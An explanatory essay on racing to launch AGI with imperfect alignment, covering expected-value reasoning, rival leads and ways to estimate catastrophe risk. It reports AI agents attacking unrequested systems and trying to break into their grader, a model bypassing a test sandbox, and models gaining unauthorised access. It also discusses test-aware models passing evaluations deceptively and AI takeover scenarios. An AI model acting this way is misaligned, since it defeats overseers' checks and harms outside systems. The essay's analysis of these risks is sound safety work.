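# Racing to launch AGI with imperfect alignment and how to judge the gamble

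## What it means to launch AGI that may not be aligned

Companies and governments that build advanced AI may launch a system before they know it is safe because they fear a rival will do so first. In the simplest case, a developer has a system that looks ready for use, but its staff estimate a real chance, perhaps one in ten, that it will cause a catastrophe. They also believe a rival is a few months behind. They can launch now, or they can spend those months on safety work and perhaps come second.

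Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most or all intellectual work as well as skilled people, though definitions vary slightly. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military importance. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) sets a higher standard, requiring AGI to match the most competent humans. Superintelligence, which is further off, is AI far better than the best humans at almost every intellectual task.

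Alignment is the degree to which an AI system reliably pursues what its developers or users intend. Developers may not know how aligned a system is, so alignment counts as imperfect when it is either incomplete or unproven, leaving a real chance of catastrophe. A catastrophe here is an outcome in which misaligned AI kills most people or permanently takes control from humanity, and q is the probability that a given launch ends in one. Launching an AGI means putting it to work, inside the company or for the public, with enough freedom that a serious failure might be irreversible. A lead is the amount of time by which one developer or country is ahead of its nearest rival.

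We can compare the options by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of a choice's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Let W be the gain from winning the race with an aligned AGI, D the size of the loss from catastrophe, and q the probability that launching leads to catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that W is 100, D is 2,000 and q is one in ten. Launching then has an expected value of 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000, or −110. If q falls to one in a hundred, the expected value is 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 2,000, or +79. A negative figure isn't enough to rule out launching, because waiting also has an expected value, which includes the chance that the rival launches something worse.

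### Why tests cannot certify alignment

A developer cannot simply measure q and launch once it is low enough. Aviation and nuclear power come close to this with safety cases, which are structured arguments from evidence about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) continues. But it treated full safety cases as an aspiration. OpenAI acknowledged that aviation's rigour is hard to match because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody designed.

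One problem is that models are tested with limited tools and little access to anything valuable, so they cannot do most of the harmful things that a more powerful system could. A model's good behaviour in these tests is evidence only about the choices it had. It takes extrapolation to predict whether the model would behave as well if it controlled a company's computers or had the skill to defeat the people watching it.

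In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) drew the same lesson from an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. They also tried to break into the program that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei argued that an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could have done catastrophic damage. He runs Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, which is a reason for some care with his account, though he also acknowledges similar, less severe incidents at Anthropic.

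A capable system may also recognise that it is being tested, which is already a concern in assessing current models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6. The reviewers were concerned that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessments, according to a machine-written summary on the news aggregator PulseAugur.

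Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of alignment if a misaligned system can tell that it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is dangerously misaligned. An aligned system would pass the developer's tests 99% of the time, and a misaligned one 20% of the time. A pass then lowers the chance of misalignment to about 2%. But if a misaligned system would recognise the tests and behave well throughout them, so that it also passes 99% of the time, a pass leaves the chance at 10%. The developer would have a clean result to show its board, but the tests would have told it nothing about whether the system is aligned.

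### Training, internal use and public release

An AI system goes through two stages, research and internal use, before its public launch. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out different safeguards for each stage. During research, the company confines models to sandboxes, which are sealed-off computing environments. Once its own staff start to use a model, it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely. When it releases the model to customers, it adds protection against misuse and against misalignment at scale.

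The launch that matters can be the start of internal use rather than the public release. A developer may use a model to write the company's code, run its experiments and help train its successor. If the model were misaligned, it could weaken the monitoring or plant flaws in the next model before any customer used it. Developers have taken this risk seriously for some time. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic assessed both internal and external use of its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models, and argued that the risk of sabotage was very low but not negligible.

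Outsiders have trouble seeing this stage because the strongest models are often unreleased. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, noted that someone who looks only at Anthropic's public models can still argue that progress has kept its old pace, apart from one jump. That argument fails once the internal models are included. Insiders may not see everything either. Anthropic warns investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its model Claude speeds up internal work.

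So a board that waits until the public release to vote may be too late. There may also be no single moment to vote on, since staff tend to expand a useful system's permissions gradually. Each time they do, the company should ask whether it could still undo a serious failure.

### Companies racing companies, states racing states

Abraham and colleagues describe the race to AGI as several overlapping races among states, firms and researchers, each with its own incentives. Companies compete for customers, investors and staff. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus as a plan to have AI improve AI and a claim that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do so. This is a critic's summary of a long legal document, but the fear it describes is commercial, and the rivals could be American.

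States compete for military and diplomatic power. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Rendall and colleagues quote the recommendation but think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence.

The race between American companies and the race between the United States and China call for different arguments. The US government could in principle hold back two American companies, but no authority has that power over the United States and China. A company that justifies its haste by pointing to China also hasn't addressed its domestic competitor, which may be the actual reason for its schedule. Abraham and colleagues merge the two races in their model by assuming that countries guide what their firms do. This is reasonable for a study of national strategy,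 but a company's board can't rely on the assumption without checking it.

### The position in late 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest look an outside group has had at the speed of development inside a leading company. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

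The measurement behind this is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR estimates that the score has climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure dropped to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guessed, with what it called substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up.

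All of these estimates are above 1, so the direction looks fairly secure, but the size is less certain. Readers also have to take much on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers. This is itself a harm of the race, since competition gives a company a reason to withhold what outsiders need to judge it.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, which the company meets when it observes or expects two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. In August, Anthropic estimated that the acceleration was below a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but found it plausible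 that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that METR calculated that the company's private figures implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards "not yet".

Anthropic then declared the threshold met in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 10 November ahead of a planned sale of shares. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Zinner points out that this does not contradict the company's statement a day earlier that its newest released model had not met the threshold, since that statement concerned a single model and the declaration concerned a trend. An addition from 2 November may matter more to anyone deciding on a launch,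 because in it Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Better measurement may not solve the problem. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. However, that research is not yet fully automated. Anthropic judged that its newest released model did not seem close to replacing all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost.

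### Recursive self-improvement and the value of a few months

METR tried to measure an early form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build the next generation faster. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI may do this by improving algorithms, chip design, or chip manufacturing capacity. If each round shortens the next by enough, the result is an "intelligence explosion", a very fast advance from AGI to superintelligence. Amodei argues that recursive self-improvement has begun across the industry, in the same essay in which he calls for slower development. So far, people are still involved. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life".

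Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculated how much AI must be helping the researchers if the pace of progress really has doubled. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. The calculation assumes that a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all of the speedup has to come from efficiency. For example, if the two used to contribute equally to growth, efficiency must now improve three times as fast for total growth to double. Cotra allows for efficiency improving two to three times as fast as before.

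Better methods require compute for experiments as well as researchers' labour. If the two matter equally and experimental compute does not grow any faster, labour has to rise by the square of the two-to-threefold factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, so Cotra estimates roughly ten times, with wide uncertainty. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, though people often misjudge how much a tool speeds them up.

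Whether progress will keep accelerating is contentious. It will if better models raise that multiplier again and the gain outruns the growing difficulty of finding new ideas; Cotra's naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. If the difficulty grows faster, the acceleration fades. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, which many frontier research tasks lack.

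Compounding changes what a lead is worth to a developer with a rival close behind, because the same lead in time becomes a larger lead in capability. Suppose two developers each improve by one unit a year, and the leader is six months, or half a unit, ahead. Suppose also that a developer's pace doubles once its models reach a certain level. When the follower reaches that level, six months after the leader, the leader is a full unit ahead, twice the original gap. If the pace rose fivefold instead, a six-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace.

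This is why a lead of a few months can seem enough to win the race, whatever the true size of today's leads. The fear is that the gap becomes a decisive advantage, meaning enough power to impose one's will on all rivals. The race also pushes developers to use their best models internally before releasing them, because speeding up research requires handing more of it to those models.

The arithmetic assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader and that capability quickly turns into power. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who doubt both. Some expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived. Others point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they change anything. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence.

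## Testing the claim that a rival's launch would be worse

A developer willing to launch an AGI despite a real chance of catastrophe usually cites a rival as the reason. The developer argues that AGI is coming whatever any single developer does, that the first to have it will gain a decisive advantage, and that the rival would misuse that advantage or build its AGI less safely. It concludes that coming second would be as bad as extinction, and that a developer should accept a large risk of catastrophe to avoid coming second.

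The conclusion fails if any of these claims fails, and many people who seem to hold the whole chain hold only part of it.

### The people who make the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential case for racing in *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), which Rendall and colleagues summarise. He feared that superintelligence could make totalitarian rule last, so he wanted the United States to compete fiercely. He also argued on safety grounds that a country with a healthy lead could "cash in" part of it for extra alignment work during an intelligence explosion, then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. This argument doesn't support a leader that keeps racing to the end, because it depends on the leader giving up part of its lead for safety.

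Amodei's version is closer to the full chain. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his September essay, in which he agrees with the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are preventing. Even if those projects avoided the risks, he writes, they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He concludes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. In November, he again called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), but insisted that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He does not claim in either statement that coming second would mean extinction.

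Donald Trump gave the shortest version of the claim when he told reporters in Ireland in September that "whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026). He did not explain what the winner would win. He said some guardrails were possible but that critics were raising things that "won't happen". Nine days later he promised the United Nations that he would encourage the technology rather than rein it in, as Stan (2026) reported in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*.

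*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, raises the comparison with extinction as a warning. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, the paper recalls the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. It cautions that officials could reason the same way about AI and tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control. If several powers did so, the paper adds, the result would be "global Russian roulette".

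The claim also has a commercial version. Amodei says Anthropic's founders expected a careful company to reduce the overall risk from AI, because other companies would copy its safety methods and compete for the staff who valued them. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and says it works better when the careful company is ahead, though being ahead also accelerates the field. He explicitly rejects rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI, so a company that launches early to beat a careless competitor can't cite him in support.

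### How far behind the rivals are

The claim that AGI is coming anyway is strong over a timescale of decades. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. But a board considering a six-month delay needs to know whether a particular rival will launch within those six months.

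The best public evidence concerns open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores to estimate that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, finds a longer gap in cybersecurity, which matters more to a defence ministry than an average score. Zhou's Chinese-language commentary *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (2026) argues that the gap keeps narrowing and notes that an earlier model, Kimi K3, ranked fourth overall among 189 models compared by the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

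These figures describe only released models. An American company's best internal model may be further ahead, and a Chinese company may also have a stronger model it hasn't released. A three-month gap in benchmark scores also doesn't mean that the follower would reach AGI three months after the leader, since the last steps may depend on computing power or on methods that benchmarks don't measure.

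The rival's speed may also depend on the leader's. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, suggests that China might choose to be a "fast follower", letting the Americans go first and using espionage to collect the results. Suppose a leader is three months ahead and pauses for six. A rival that works independently would be three months ahead when the pause ends. A rival that gets half its speed from copying would catch up after three months and then, with nothing left to copy, slow to half its old pace, so it would end up only a month and a half ahead. The leader loses first place in both cases, but it falls less far behind a rival that relied on copying.

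Many safety measures take far less time than that. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that their effect on the race is so small that even its direction is uncertain. This argument is more convincing for testing and security than for a delay as long as the lead.

### From better models to military dominance

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he objects that Amodei never shows how a lead in models becomes domination. A country can lead in benchmark scores and trail in robotics, factories or the number of institutions that actually use AI. Drones need minerals, components, production lines and trained units as well as software. Bauschard wants to know whether an advantage works outside a benchmark, whether the other side can counter it, and whether it will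 outlast the next model release. An advantage would meet his test, for example, if China could attack American weapons and infrastructure through cyberspace and American systems couldn't detect the attacks, counter them or recover.

The most detailed case against a decisive advantage is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. James Fearon's essay starts from the fact that a state can use nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has a tiny economy and a population 7% the size of that of the United States, yet its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A rival with AGI could grow much richer and still be unable to conquer such a country.

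Fearon argues that to escape this, the owner of an AGI would need either a first strike that reliably disarmed its enemy or a near-perfect defence. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at about the same time. Even an AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success, because the strike would involve thousands of uncertain steps and nobody can rehearse the whole operation under real conditions. The target could make the problem harder with decoys, random movements and command systems cut off from outside networks. A perfect missile defence would face similar problems, and an enemy could respond by smuggling in a bomb.

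Fearon compares a conflict between conventional powers to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win. A conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The weaker side can outbid the stronger if it cares more about what is at stake, and a country fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

Fearon does allow for smaller gains. AGI could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, and one-sided superiority in cyberwarfare could make conventional operations much more powerful, at least for a while. He also excludes from his conclusion highly effective mind control, against which he sees little defence. He offers no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security, so his essay is evidence about what a rival could do with AGI but not about q.

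The obvious reply is that superintelligence may find methods nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. But Bauschard asks why we should assume that the United States would still control an AI that powerful. Fearon adds that no system of accountability would be secure enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers. The argument for racing works best in a middle range of capability, where the AI can overcome a nuclear power's defences but still obeys its owner. That range may exist, but an adviser who relies on it should explain why they think it does.

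Even a mistaken belief in decisive advantage can be dangerous. Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders expect AGI to do, whatever it can really do. A government that expects to lose everything may attack its rival's AI programme first, with cyberattacks, sabotage, assassinations or missiles. Chinese leaders might instead be content to follow, or might doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Rendall and colleagues think a preventive war is hard to imagine while superintelligence remains theoretical and both countries have nuclear weapons, but would be more likely if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. American officials who say the winner takes everything therefore give Beijing a reason to stop them.

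Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell what their rivals have, so a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage in effect replies that speed is the danger, because competitors are already cutting corners on safety. Kreps's case also depends on transparency, which a close race tends to reduce, as Anthropic's redactions suggest.

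### Whether the rival would be more dangerous

Amodei's passage combines two fears that need different evidence. A rival might lose control of its AGI, or it might keep control and use the system to dominate others. A single launch can't end both ways, so an adviser who adds together the full harm of both outcomes overstates the danger.

If the fear is loss of control, the claim depends on whether the rival's q is higher than one's own. Nobody has published a good comparison, and recent incidents don't settle the question because both countries have had them. AsiaOne's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, records that Kimi K3 bypassed a testing sandbox at the UK AI Security Institute. The American incidents include the Hugging Face attack and four that Anthropic disclosed in September, in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access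 to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests.

China's rules don't show clear negligence either. In May its cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines for AI agents that require developers to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour. Chinese standards allow outside safety assessments, but China, unlike Amodei, has not proposed embedding evaluators within companies. Rules are weak evidence of what developers do, and outsiders have seen less of how Chinese laboratories work than METR saw at Anthropic.

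Some Chinese commentators make the American argument in reverse. Zhong (2026) blames the United States for paying too little attention to safety and cites the Hugging Face incident as proof. The commentary, *Who Takes the Blame if AI Gets Out of Control?*, appeared in Chinese on the website of *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. A reader in Beijing could conclude from it that an American launch would be worse.

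The commercial version of this claim has the same problem. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reproduces the resignation statement of Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic and said that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a colleague who stayed, replied that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence. If five companies each race because they believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. A company may be safer than its competitors, but its directors should want someone outside the company to make that judgement.

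### Whether coming second is as bad as extinction

Suppose the rival's AGI is aligned with the rival's wishes. The argument for treating this as an existential loss is that the rival's rule could be permanent. Dictatorships have usually ended through the death of a ruler, a revolt, a coup or defeat in war. A regime with superintelligent surveillance, persuasion and weapons might prevent any of these from ending its rule. Rendall and colleagues call the fear of enduring totalitarian rule reasonable for this reason, even though they oppose racing.

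But people under such a regime would still be alive, and many might have lives worth living. They might regain their freedom, even if the chance is small, whereas extinction is permanent. And if Fearon is right, countries with their own nuclear weapons could resist a rival's demands on anything vital, so a lead in AI alone would not be enough to establish a lasting world dictatorship.

The comparison should also include the risks of winning. Rendall and colleagues warn that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. Fearon cites research on how a head of state or company leader could build an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person. If winning also carries a risk of permanent tyranny, coming second is worse only by the difference between that risk and the risk of tyranny under the rival.

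Some invented numbers show how much the separate claims matter. Suppose an adviser thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival launches during the proposed delay. If it does, the adviser puts the chance that the launch gives it a decisive and controllable advantage at 30%, and the chance that it then uses that advantage to impose lasting rule at 50%. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of lasting rule by the rival, which is serious and close to the 10% chance of catastrophe that the developer would accept by launching. But the two percentages are comparable only if lasting rule by the rival is about as bad as extinction. If it is half as bad, the 9% counts the same as a 4.5% chance of extinction. The risk that the rival loses control of its system is additional and needs a separate estimate.

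### How Chinese leaders see the race

Chinese officials treat loss of control as a real possibility, and their public statements do not describe a race to superintelligence. The Reuters report on AsiaOne quotes Xi Jinping as saying in July that AI should "always remain under human control". It also describes a safety framework, issued under the cyberspace regulator's guidance in 2024, that did not rule out that AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The 2025 version added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence.

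Other officials worry more about immediate threats. The minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. Catherine Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026) that his essay is most concerned with social stability and doesn't mention human extinction. When reporters asked about Amodei's September essay, the Foreign Ministry condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition", the state-run *Global Times* reported in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026).

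The strongest warning came in *Qiushi*. In *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay in Chinese, Qing Yuan (2026) sees signs that frontier models are escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan also warns that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website republished that part eleven days later as *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the wording is unlikely to be a mistake.

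*Qiushi* is an official Party publication, but an essay in it isn't a government decision. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest in an outlet this authoritative, while others may read it as the journal's own view. The essay doesn't call for slower development. Its recommendations, which the website republished as *Working Together to Build a Just and Reasonable Global AI Governance System* (2026), include human control, firm safety limits, room for industry to experiment, and cooperation that starts with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. The essay also blames unilateral export controls for weakening trust between the major powers.

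Chinese scholars and companies don't speak for the state, and their views are less uniform. Xin Qiang of Fudan University told the *Global Times* that fear of China was pushing safety aside in American policy. Di, a Chinese scholar, argues in *China's AI Strategy* that China prefers specialised, practical systems to speculative breakthroughs towards AGI. Yet the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu says in Geopolitechs' *An exclusive interview with Zhipu CEO* that AGI has been the company's long-term goal since its founding. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu also wants its next model to be "fully self-training". He has the impression that Chinese companies take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

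The Chinese state is also funding work towards AGI. Hannas, Chang and Chou found in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are exploring alternative routes to AGI, in which AI learns by acting in real environments. The Wire China, a business magazine, says it is a misconception that Beijing's focus on economic uses means China isn't serious about AGI.

A country can want AGI without racing to be first. Rendall and colleagues note that neither the United States nor China has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and that Washington has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip exports to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". But a secret programme would leave the same public record,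 so official statements can't rule one out. China's position can also change. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, found that Chinese policy has shifted between control and growth as leaders have changed their view of how far ahead or behind the country is. An American sprint to beat China could therefore prompt China to start racing.

### What advisers did in RAND's exercise

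RAND has tested how people reason about two competing national projects. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of an exercise from RAND's "Day After AGI" series. Participants discussed options with a simulated National Security Advisor and recommended a course of action for the US president. They first received intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided on a $200 billion programme to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company asked for government support and claimed that it had already crossed a threshold representing AGI.

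Participants had to decide whether to believe both technical claims, and they wanted the government to be able to check such claims quickly. They debated what harm would follow if China got there first and whether the advantage would last. Those who saw a large first-mover advantage favoured a more aggressive response, including bypassing normal government procedures. Participants who thought falling behind China was worse than the threat to humanity wanted to speed up American work or counter China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Many also supported capital investment and looser energy rules to help American companies.

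This structured discussion can't predict what a real president would do. The scenario also presented the Chinese crash programme as an intelligence finding, so participants couldn't find out whether the race was real. Still, their recommendations followed from beliefs about first-mover advantage and the time available, the parts of the argument with the weakest evidence.

### What an adviser should ask for

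Before accepting that losing the race is an existential threat, an adviser should ask for:

- The name of the rival, and whether it is foreign or domestic.
- The lead in months for the capability that matters, with a range, the method of measurement and a note of whether it covers unreleased models.
- An estimate of how much of the rival's progress depends on copying the leader, and so how far the rival would get during a delay.
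- A step-by-step account of how the rival's AGI would overcome nuclear deterrence and other defences, including the time needed to build and deploy the weapons.
- The same kind of safety evidence for both sides, such as incident records and independent tests, with an outsider's judgement of which has the higher q.
- Separate probabilities for the rival losing control and for the rival using an aligned AGI to dominate.
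- The reasons for thinking that domination would be permanent, and the safeguards against a similar abuse of power at home.
- The best evidence that the rival is not racing, with official statements kept apart from the views of scholars and companies.
- A forecast of what the rival would do if it believed it was about to lose.
- A commitment about how the leader would spend its lead on safety, and what finding would make it stop.
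- A statement of who benefits if the claim is accepted, since interested groups have exaggerated foreign threats before.

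## Estimating the chance of catastrophe and showing it to others

No one has launched an AGI before, so a board has to estimate q rather than look it up. A single number from the safety team won't persuade colleagues who want to launch. They need to see how the team reached that number and what they would have to reject to get a lower one.

### Breaking the risk into steps

The usual method is to list the things that would all have to go wrong, estimate the chance of each on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened, and multiply. Suppose a safety team makes these guesses about a launch:

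- There is a 40% chance that the system's goals are seriously wrong.
- If they are, there is a 50% chance that nobody notices before the launch.
- If nobody notices, there is a 50% chance that the system is able to take control.
- If it is able to, there is a 50% chance that nobody stops it.

Then q is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5%. Doubling any factor doubles the result, so if the chance of wrong goals is 80%, q is 10%. A director who accepts the other estimates but puts the chance that the system could take control at only 5% gets a q of 0.5%. The director and the safety team now know that they disagree about what the system can do and can investigate that.

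The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith made a well-known estimate of this kind in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He multiplied six probabilities, starting with a 65% chance that people could build sufficiently capable AI by 2070 and an 80% chance that they would then have strong reasons to, and got about 5%. He later raised this to more than 10%. The original figure understates the risk for a board with a finished system, because it includes the chance that nobody builds one. Without the first two probabilities, the 5% becomes about 10%.

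### Objections to multiplying guesses

People often estimate each step separately and forget that the steps are connected. Suppose the safety team doesn't know whether alignment is easy or hard, and thinks both equally likely. If it is easy, the four probabilities are 10%, 20%, 20% and 20%. If it is hard, they are 70%, 80%, 80% and 80%. The averages are the same 40%, 50%, 50% and 50% as before, but q is now 18%, the average of almost zero if alignment is easy and 36% if it is hard. The team was wrong to keep using 50% for the later steps, because if the system's goals have turned out wrong, alignment is probably hard, and the chance that nobody notices rises to about 73%.

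Each extra step also tends to lower the estimated risk, because few people feel comfortable writing 98% for anything. Five steps at 80% each give 33%, and ten give 11%. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. One check is to list everything that would have to go right for the launch to be safe. A long list exaggerates the risk for the same reason, so if the two estimates are far apart, the team hasn't yet learned much from either.

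A chain of steps describes only one route to catastrophe. If that route has a 5% chance and a separate route has a 3% chance, the total is about 8%. Nobody can be sure they have thought of every route.

Small errors also compound. If each of the four guesses could be off by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, q could be anywhere from 1% to 25%. The team should report that range. It is wide, but it rules out the claim that the risk is negligible, and it shows which guess most needs better evidence.

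### What researchers and forecasters estimate

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those contacted. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The mean was about 16%, because a minority gave very high figures. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. When the question specified that humans would be unable to control the AI, the median rose to 10%. This narrower event should have been less likely, so many respondents evidently didn't have a settled number in mind.

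The survey is also old. Rendall and colleagues note that the same respondents gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, a date that now looks very late.

Forecasters with strong track records have given much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, these forecasters gave a median estimate of 0.38% for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, compared with 3% for the AI specialists who took part. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but few people changed their minds. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC in December 2024 that he put the chance of extinction within 30 years at 10% to 20%.

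Paul Christiano's recent estimate covers a much shorter period. He helped invent the method of training AI from human feedback, and he now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In November he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that an AI takeover within the next year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk". He thought the risk would be significantly higher if developers went ahead at full speed without precautions that significantly slowed them down. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he was speaking as a private citizen.

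Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes Christiano's description of a takeover, in which AI systems would be pursuing goals and making the decisions that matter on Earth, and people would be as powerless to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. Christiano thinks it "reasonably likely" that many people would die. This is a weaker claim than the prediction attributed to him in the article's subtitle, that AI will probably kill most of us.

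A 10% risk over a year differs from q because it includes futures in which nobody builds a superintelligence that year. Christiano also puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down. If a takeover requires superintelligence, and the risk without a slowdown is above 10%, the risk once somebody has built a superintelligence is above 30%. A board about to launch such a system should start from the 30%.

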